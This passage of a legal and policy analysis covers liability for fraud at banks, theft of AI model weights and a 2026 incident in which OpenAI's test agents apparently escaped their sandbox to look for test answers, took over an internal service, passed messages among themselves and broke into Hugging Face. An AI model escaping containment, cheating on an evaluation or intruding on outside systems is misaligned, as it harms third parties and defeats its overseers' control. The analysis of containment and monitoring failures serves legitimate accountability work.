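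Interviews provide more direct evidence. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said the prospect of repaying victims led its chief executive to review its defences, and that the rule was the main reason for its investment. It introduced new fraud detection models and began holding risky payments so it could check them. Firms that already repaid victims reported smaller changes, mostly in how they monitored incoming money. This difference is what one would expect if liability caused the changes, although the firms were speaking to a regulator's consultants and may have said what the regulator hoped to hear.

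Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, look much less favourable. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier. (The match with the amount that firms repaid over 18 months is a coincidence.) UK Finance includes international payments and counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier counted scams when they happened.

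Frontier attributed a similar rise in 2025 to delays in reporting. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concerned scams that predated the rule. This explanation is weaker for 2026, because with an 18-month delay, claims from the first half of the year would concern scams from the second half of 2024, and the rule covered about half of that period. Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so it could not tell whether investment scams had fallen. The reduction in quickly reported scams is well supported, but it is too early to say that APP fraud as a whole has fallen.

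Some criminals probably switched to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international APP scams had been stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses to scams through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule.

Displacement of scams to international payments could cancel most or all of the rule's net benefit. Frontier estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention and administration, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. It then added £18 million for a likely fall in scams not yet reported and subtracted £39 million on the assumption that the rule caused the whole increase in international scams. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still considers a net gain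 likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

### Customers' caution and delayed payments

Frontier found no evidence that repaying victims makes customers careless, a common objection to repayment. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that rejections for lack of caution fell to 2% in early 2026.

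These figures are a weak test. Firms told Frontier that the caution exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless, so a low rejection rate may only mean that carelessness is hard to prove. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a protection they have not heard of, but that could change as more people learn about it.

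Stronger checks also delay or block some legitimate payments. Frontier found that this mainly affects payments that firms consider risky, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad. The total number of Faster Payments continued to grow. But Frontier did not estimate what the delayed and blocked payments cost customers. Before the rule began, the regulator had estimated this cost at £6 million to £25 million a year. A cost of £25 million would cancel much or all of the £17 million to £29 million net gain.

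### The banks' objections

Banks complain that they pay for crimes that begin elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that two-thirds of APP scams start on technology platforms, which the banks accuse of profiting from the scams. According to regulator figures cited by Frontier, online platforms account for 69% of scams but only 30% of losses, while calls and texts account for another 31% of losses.

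This is a good argument for making platforms and telephone companies pay a share, but not for exempting banks. A bank can hold a suspicious payment or close a criminal's account, whatever website the scam started on, and the evaluation suggests that banks did more of this once they had to repay customers. But if platforms paid nothing, they would have little financial reason to remove fraudulent advertisements.

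Smaller firms also worry about the cost. At most firms in Frontier's sample, annual repayments fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6% of revenue. Some firms fear that these costs will discourage new competitors or lead banks to turn away riskier customers. Frontier found no clear evidence of either effect in the first year, but a year is a short time to detect them.

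Total repayments did not increase, because firms repaid a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Losses fell by £73 million. Under the old repayment rates, customers would have saved about £34 million of that and firms the other £39 million, but the higher rates passed the firms' saving on to customers. The extra cost to the industry as a whole therefore came from prevention and administration.

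### Why repayment is practical for bank fraud

A bank statement shows how much left the account and when, so the bank can usually work out the repayment without going to court. The British rule also avoids most arguments about fault, since customers don't have to identify the weakness in the bank's security. By contrast, Patco's claim depended on the quality of its bank's security, and the company was still in court after three years.

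Because the victim is a customer, the bank knows who the person is, already has a channel for complaints and can return the money to the same account. It can also warn the customer before a suspicious payment, which it could not do for a stranger. The rule is harder to apply when one of the firms is outside the system. For example, a British regulator cannot easily make a foreign bank pay half of a loss, and the rule excludes international payments, among others.

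Finally, banks can usually afford to pay. The British cap limits each claim to £85,000 but still covers more than 95% of qualifying losses by value, so it protects firms from very large claims at little cost to victims. Because a bank faces thousands of small claims, it can also predict its annual bill fairly well and compare it with the cost of better security. An AI developer might not be able to predict the cost of a rare disaster caused by an AI model.

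Even in banking, repayment covers only victims' financial losses. Frontier cites a survey in which 85% of APP fraud victims reported long-term effects, and the scams can cause distress, shame and a loss of trust. The British rule doesn't compensate victims for these harms, and can reduce them only by giving banks a reason to stop scams before the money leaves the account.

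## Theft of model weights from AI developers

A bank can return stolen money and cancel a stolen card. An AI developer has no equivalent remedy when someone copies its model weights, because the copy works as well as the original and the thief can make more. The theft may also go unnoticed because the developer still has its weights, whereas a fraudulent payment shows up on a bank statement.

### What a thief gains

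*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost far less, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

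A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close a customer's account. None of these controls works once a thief runs the model on their own computers. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can remove the model's safety training.

Someone who steals model weights gets a working model. Stolen source code or customer data can also do serious harm but does not provide one, and a rival who learns a training technique must still pay to train a model with it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this kind of research know-how, which exists in code, documents and people's memories, and which an employee can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because the largest models take up terabytes of storage and most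 work on a model does not require a full copy.

### Five levels of security

RAND divides attackers into five categories by their skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each:

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, and capable groups for which the developer is a low priority |
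| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, the developer would keep weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers were using the model. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people who are trying to make SL5 possible for American developers by 2028.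 A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as guidance, not as a mandatory standard.

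Courts could still use such guidance in a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court found the owner careless because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer that omitted a cheap SL2 measure would have a weak defence, although one that failed to reach SL5 could argue that nobody yet knew how to do so.

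### Where developers stand

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, because the companies do not publish their levels.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised stricter protection against weight theft once a model crossed certain capability thresholds, such as being able to help people create dangerous weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced a stricter set of protections, ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

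In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

The exclusions remained in 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic's protections cover criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. It has an interest in presenting its shortfall as normal, but the statement is consistent with Thiergart's estimate. Anthropic also lists ten security controls,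 with caveats on six. The public version of the report omits the caveats and does not identify the six controls, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps are.

Google DeepMind refers directly to RAND's levels. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of AI companies' safety plans, the company recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. The highest level is for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations, with no details and no way to hold the company to them. The recommendations also do not describe how secure Google DeepMind's weights are now.

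Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. Developers are adding data centres whose security varies, and attackers are becoming more capable as AI improves. Theft may also become more attractive to rivals if developers block other kinds of copying, such as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. In its plans for future safety work, Anthropic writes that its preparedness in security and several other areas must improve "quickly and dramatically".

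### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known loss of weights is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta intended to share the weights only with approved researchers, but they leaked within about a week of the announcement. RAND describes the leak as irreversible. It counts a leak at the French developer Mistral, which the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024, as arguably a second case. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. This may be why the International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. A legal duty to secure weights would need to cover copies that developers give to partners.

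The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that developers' defences work. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups also go undiscovered for years.

The most prominent prosecution for stealing AI technology involved an insider and did not concern model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding started his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying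 Google's technology.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the trade secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

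Each trade secret count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received one day less than a year. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to the case, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

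The authorities could identify and arrest Ding because he worked in the United States under his own name, which a foreign intelligence agency's hackers would not do. Even so, almost two and a half years passed between the first charges and the sentence. Google was a victim in the case and faced no charges. Under American law, an owner that does not take reasonable measures to keep its trade secrets secret loses legal protection for them but does not pay a fine.

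Several security lapses in 2026 also exposed assets other than weights. The table draws on VentureBeat (2026) and, for the April incident, on ai.rud.is.

| Month | Company | What outsiders obtained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | Four terabytes of data, including references to Meta's training methods | Meta suspended the partnership, and a class action followed within five days |
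| March | Anthropic | 513,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, which it published by mistake | Anthropic withdrew the software package |
| April | Anthropic | Use of several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, by contractors at its data suppliers | Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it |
| May | OpenAI | Credentials from its internal code repositories | OpenAI began replacing security certificates |

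Weights matter so much because a developer cannot recall them once they are stolen. In one of the two Anthropic incidents, contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but the company could cut them off because the model was still running under its control. In the other, it could not recall copies of the Claude Code software that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI's lapse resembles Tesco Bank's failure to extend a known fix to its debit cards. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have prevented the breach, but had not yet applied them to the two employees' devices that the attackers compromised. A regulator with access to the company's records could identify this kind of failure without deciding how to stop a determined state attacker.

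### Who bears the loss

A developer already has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, because a competitor that obtains them gets an expensive product for almost nothing. The developer's own loss L in the earlier expression x + p(x)L is therefore large, unlike Tesco Bank's.

The total harm H can still be much larger than L. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and cost other people $4 billion through misuse. A security measure costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. The developer would not buy it, because it saves the developer only an expected $10 million a year, even though it saves society as a whole an expected $50 million. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either loss.

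The thefts that cost a developer the most may not be the most dangerous. A rival company that steals a model might take many customers but have little interest in hurting anyone, while a terrorist group might use the model to hurt people without taking any customers. Commercial losses also shrink when a newer model makes the stolen one obsolete, although the old model may remain just as useful for crime.

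Commercial incentives probably explain why most leading developers have reached about SL2, but they are less likely to justify SL4 or SL5, which cost much more and may slow research. RAND argues that letting each organisation set its own security requirements is reasonable when it bears the consequences itself, but is a problem when a failure could harm the wider public.

Most victims of misuse would be strangers to the developer, such as patients at a hospital that shuts down after an attack with a stolen model.

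### The thief as an intervening cause

Existing law may not make the developer pay these victims. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, Arnold (2023) warned that courts might treat a criminal's acts, or the criminal's changes to a model, as intervening causes that free even a careless developer from liability. Arnold also considered it unclear what security the law requires of developers.

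Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence law already covers careless storage of dangerous weights is more favourable to victims. But the chain of events could be longer than in his example of a thief who kills. A thief might sell the weights to someone who removes the safeguards, and a third person might then use the model in an attack. The developer's lawyers could argue that any one of these acts was the real cause of the harm.

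Developers would struggle to claim that theft was unforeseeable, since Anthropic and others have publicly warned of it. It would be harder to determine whether reasonable care would have prevented it. If a state steals weights from a developer with good SL3 security, and no competitor could have stopped the attack either, a court may find no negligence. Victims could argue that the developer should not have trained a model it could not protect. That would be a much bolder claim than alleging that a control was missing, and would require a judge to decide which models companies may build.

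The victims would also need to prove that the stolen model made a difference. If similar models were already available to the public, the developer could argue that the attacker would have used one of those.

Kierans and colleagues find a clearer rule in nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm caused by third parties if it failed to maintain adequate security. They argue that AI companies should be responsible on the same basis. Under this rule, a developer with inadequate security could not escape liability by pointing to the theft as an intervening cause, but victims would get no help if a thief succeeded despite adequate security.

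### Arnold's proposals

Arnold asked Congress to consider two ways to strengthen developers' incentives to protect their weights. Congress could make developers strictly liable for harm from the malicious use of stolen or openly released weights, or it could impose a legal duty to keep weights secure. Arnold separately recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some deployers, the companies that put models to use, would share this liability with developers.

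Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm caused with its stolen model weights even if the thief was a state that no available security could have stopped. The developer would have a reason to consider whether to train or keep a dangerous model at all, as well as how to protect it. But the damages could exceed what the developer can pay, making it judgment-proof and weakening that incentive.

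A duty to secure weights, like New York's rules for banks, would apply before any theft. Arnold recommended, at a minimum, that leading developers maintain adequate security and that a qualified agency update the requirements over time. A few laws now require some protection of weights.

Arnold also pointed out that if the law penalised only theft, a developer could avoid the penalty by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The law would then encourage the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

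How strong this temptation is depends on the developer's business. Under a law that penalises only theft, a developer does better financially by keeping its weights private if

V > x + p(x)D

where V is the extra profit from keeping them private, x is the cost of security, p(x) is the chance of theft and D is the damages the developer would owe after one. For a company that earns billions of dollars by selling access to its models, V is probably large enough to outweigh the liability. The temptation is greater for a small developer, or for a large one that makes its money from something else, such as advertising.

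Arnold's version of strict liability avoids this problem by covering openly released weights as well. The drawback is that developers would have to pay for misuse by anyone who downloaded their models, which could stop many of them from releasing weights. Arnold called open release a major source of innovation and suggested two ways to limit the damage:

- **Safe harbour:** Developers could apply for protection from strict liability. If they could qualify through good security, they would have less reason to publish their weights to escape liability. But victims might receive nothing when a thief defeated a protected developer's defences.
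- **Largest developers only:** Congress could limit liability to the companies with the most powerful systems and the resources to secure them. This would spare smaller open-source projects. It would not stop a large company from releasing its weights if the law penalised only theft, and it would leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

Arnold also suggested that Congress could support open-source work through secure, subsidised computing platforms.

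A duty to secure weights, like liability for their theft, can tempt developers to publish them, because published weights no longer need to be secured. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that is already public, and argues that developers should consider the risks before releasing one. Another of Arnold's recommendations would make it harder for developers to avoid these obligations through open release. It would require them to build safeguards against misuse that people cannot easily remove, which is difficult when anyone can download and alter the weights.

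## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data. Nobody had stolen the models, and OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI had an interest in presenting itself well, but the report disclosed several damaging facts.

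OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit computer security flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking. The models operated as agents that could run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems.

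Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with stronger safeguards. The other, a research model for internal use only, did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's first announcement, they inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and went looking for them.

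### Six weeks of warning signs

The breach followed a series of smaller failures inside OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of an internal software service; staff let the test continue after an alert |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover, shuts down the service, adds restrictions and resumes hacking tests |
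| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the internal service to pass messages to each other, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not discover that the agents had administrator control of the service until a week later, when their heavy use took it down.

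Like Tesco Bank after Visa's warning, OpenAI fixed only part of the problem. It closed the route it had found, then let the same kind of test continue. The managers responsible for security incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What the agents took

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that handle datasets for Hugging Face's live service. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private datasets and put some of the data in public repositories. One agent changed a copy of Hugging Face's private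 source code, but the change never reached the live service.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, including one to store stolen credentials and attack tools. They took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

### Isolation, monitoring, detection and notice

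OpenAI's most obvious failure was in isolation, because the sandbox did not keep the agents off the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI could not have fixed in advance. But ExploitGym measures whether models can find and use such flaws, so OpenAI had reason to expect an attempt and to put more barriers behind the first.

The failure in monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. A test of hacking ability needs a model that is willing to hack, but OpenAI could still have kept monitoring on, since alerts sent only to staff would not change the model's score.

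OpenAI and California's attorney general disagree about how OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI first announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face.

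The technical report supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert on 19 July, but for a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them, and the two firms realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, four days after the attack ended, but as a customer worried about its own data, so it did not yet know that its own models were responsible.

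Hugging Face could not identify the attacker either. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes its 16 July announcement, which described an AI-driven attack but said the model was "still not known". A victim that cannot identify the source of an attack cannot sue anyone, so compensation for containment failures depends heavily on developers' own records and honesty.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after, well within the 72 hours that New York allows banks. But OpenAI had discovered the takeover of the internal service on 5 July. If a rule like New York's had covered that takeover, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

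The first public account also gave few details. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, the head of CSET, called for "far more details". In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, but OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its announcement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report later.

### Later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

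On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, only a small number of cases in which models had used other people's exposed credentials. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, cites press reports from September of more incidents, in which an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and others tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library.

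Anthropic has had incidents too. The nonprofits cite an ABC News report that one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and a Reuters report that another got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data. These incidents differ widely in seriousness. A false tip is not an intrusion, but the developer still failed to prevent its model from acting on an outside organisation.

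California's complaint, which contains the largest specific figure for one company, alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure alone does not show how many of those agents reached outside systems or did any harm, but it suggests that the Hugging Face breach was an extreme case of a recurring problem.

### How the case reverses the bank's position

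When criminals attacked Tesco Bank, the bank was both careless and a victim, and the people at risk were its customers. In the Hugging Face case, the careless operator, OpenAI, was the source of the attack. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target for OpenAI's tests. The owners of the accounts on other services may have had no dealings with OpenAI.

This difference weakens the developer's own incentive to take care. In the earlier expression x + p(x)L, the developer's loss L is probably smaller after a containment failure than after a theft of its weights. Most of the direct harm from the July breach fell on others, and OpenAI reports that the breach did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI still faces investigations and damage to its reputation, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July gave it another reason to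 improve containment.

Containment also slows research, which is costly in a highly competitive industry. OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so x, the cost of containment, includes this loss as well as spending on equipment and staff.

### The intent problem in hacking law

If a human employee had deliberately broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under section 1030, the main American hacking statute. Its central offences require that a person intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or knowingly send code or commands and intentionally cause damage. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the intent requirement could limit hacking laws in some cases because legislators wrote it for human offenders, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability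 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

A prosecutor would need to show that someone at OpenAI had the required intent. Staff gave the agents hacking tasks inside a test but did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The best evidence against them is that a team saw agents reach the internet in May and the on-call staff let a test continue in June. Those facts may show that people disregarded a risk, but not that anyone meant the agents to enter another company's computers.

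Repeated incidents could change this, because a developer that kept running the same test after learning that its agents had attacked outsiders would know that another attack was likely. If staff were practically certain that one would happen, a court might infer intent. The 80 losses of control that California alleges could therefore matter, depending on what OpenAI knew about each one and when.

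The same problem affects Hugging Face's right to sue under section 1030, because a civil claim requires a violation of the statute. The section also excludes claims for negligent software design. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, has announced a bill to clarify that hacking penalties can apply to AI companies.

### A negligence claim by Hugging Face

Ohm suggested state tort law as one alternative. Negligence does not require intent, and OpenAI's own report would supply much of the evidence that a claimant usually lacks. Hugging Face could point to the warnings in May and June, the decision to let the test continue, and the missing safeguards.

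OpenAI could reply that its precautions were normal for the industry. Its spokesperson argued that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). But as Choi explains, following common practice is no defence if the whole industry is lax.

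OpenAI has better arguments about shared fault and the type of harm. Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and some of its users had exposed their credentials online. A court could reduce the damages if it found that Hugging Face had also been careless. Hugging Face's losses also appear to be mainly financial, such as the cost of investigating the attack and replacing credentials. The usual bar on claims for purely financial loss could apply, because it is unclear how far the exception for data breaches would help a company whose own systems were attacked.

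A victim may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for security work. A company that does business with AI developers may value good relations with them more than damages. If so, the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter carelessness, and public authorities have to deter it instead.

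### Consumer protection law and the state investigations

Ohm also suggested applying the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Many states have similar laws. A company can violate these laws by promising the public that its testing is secure when it is not. It can also violate the federal ban through a practice that causes consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. Neither violation requires proof that anyone intended to hack.

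State officials adopted this approach within weeks. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, ordered OpenAI to preserve all materials about the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They wrote that the intrusion may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. City & State PA (2026) quotes their warning that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States".

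Consumer law fits some of the facts awkwardly. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company was only using it internally. Nobody had bought it, and the main victim was another business. The states have a stronger case if they can show that OpenAI misled its customers about how it tests models in general.

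Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California served its own subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to reports that week, the FTC was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

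Delaware has also served a subpoena. The state had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company only a year earlier (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

### Two lawsuits in California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The suit accuses the company of violating the state's unfair competition law and creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's safety or rights. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring and sandboxes. He wants the court to impose civil penalties, order OpenAI to change its practices, and make it give up profits from those at issue.

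A public nuisance claim avoids two weaknesses of the other claims. The state does not have to show that OpenAI intended the attack, and it can seek an order to prevent harm to people who have not yet suffered any. But penalties and surrendered profits would not compensate Hugging Face. The claim would also extend a doctrine better known for its use against pollution and blocked roads, so its success is uncertain.

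The lawsuit also illustrates how hard it is to investigate a developer without a supervisor's powers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. New York's bank examiners, by contrast, found Rocket Mortgage's unreported incidents by asking during an inspection. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. The state's allegations have not been tested in court.

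The four nonprofits had filed their own suit in the same court four days earlier, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also rely on the unfair competition law, but they argue much more broadly that the companies have no reliable way to control their most advanced models and that the court must stop them.

### Ordinary carelessness or an abnormally dangerous activity

Bonta treats the breach as ordinary carelessness on a large scale. In his complaint, he rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack foreseeable, arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI does not accept that it broke the law and calls the incident unprecedented. But in its remedy, it also treats the breach as an engineering problem that better containment, monitoring, training and incident response can solve.

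Others think the activity is too dangerous for a rule based on reasonable care. The Tech Policy Press article published after the breach argued that courts should treat advanced AI like explosives, and Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The nonprofits do not ask for strict liability, but their claim that nobody can reliably control these systems would support it.

A leading restatement of American tort law defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Running models that can hack, with their safeguards reduced, probably meets the second condition because few organisations do it, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI in general.

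The first condition is a much greater obstacle. The Hugging Face breach caused no reported physical harm, although a similar attack on a hospital could. Evidence in OpenAI's own report suggests that reasonable care might well have prevented the breach. Staff could have stopped the test in June, or kept the product safeguards running as alarms. On these facts, negligence describes the breach better than abnormal danger.

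The argument for strict liability would be much stronger if agents escaped from a developer that had heeded every warning and used every available control, because the victims could then recover nothing under negligence law. But even a strictly liable developer could be unable to pay the damages. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning, in its November filing for a public share sale, that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover.

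## Security duties that frontier AI developers already have

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already had security laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. The relevant part of the EU's AI Act had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

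The three state laws require a large developer to publish a description of its security and follow it, but only the EU requires the security itself to be adequate.

### California: developers write their own rules

*California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

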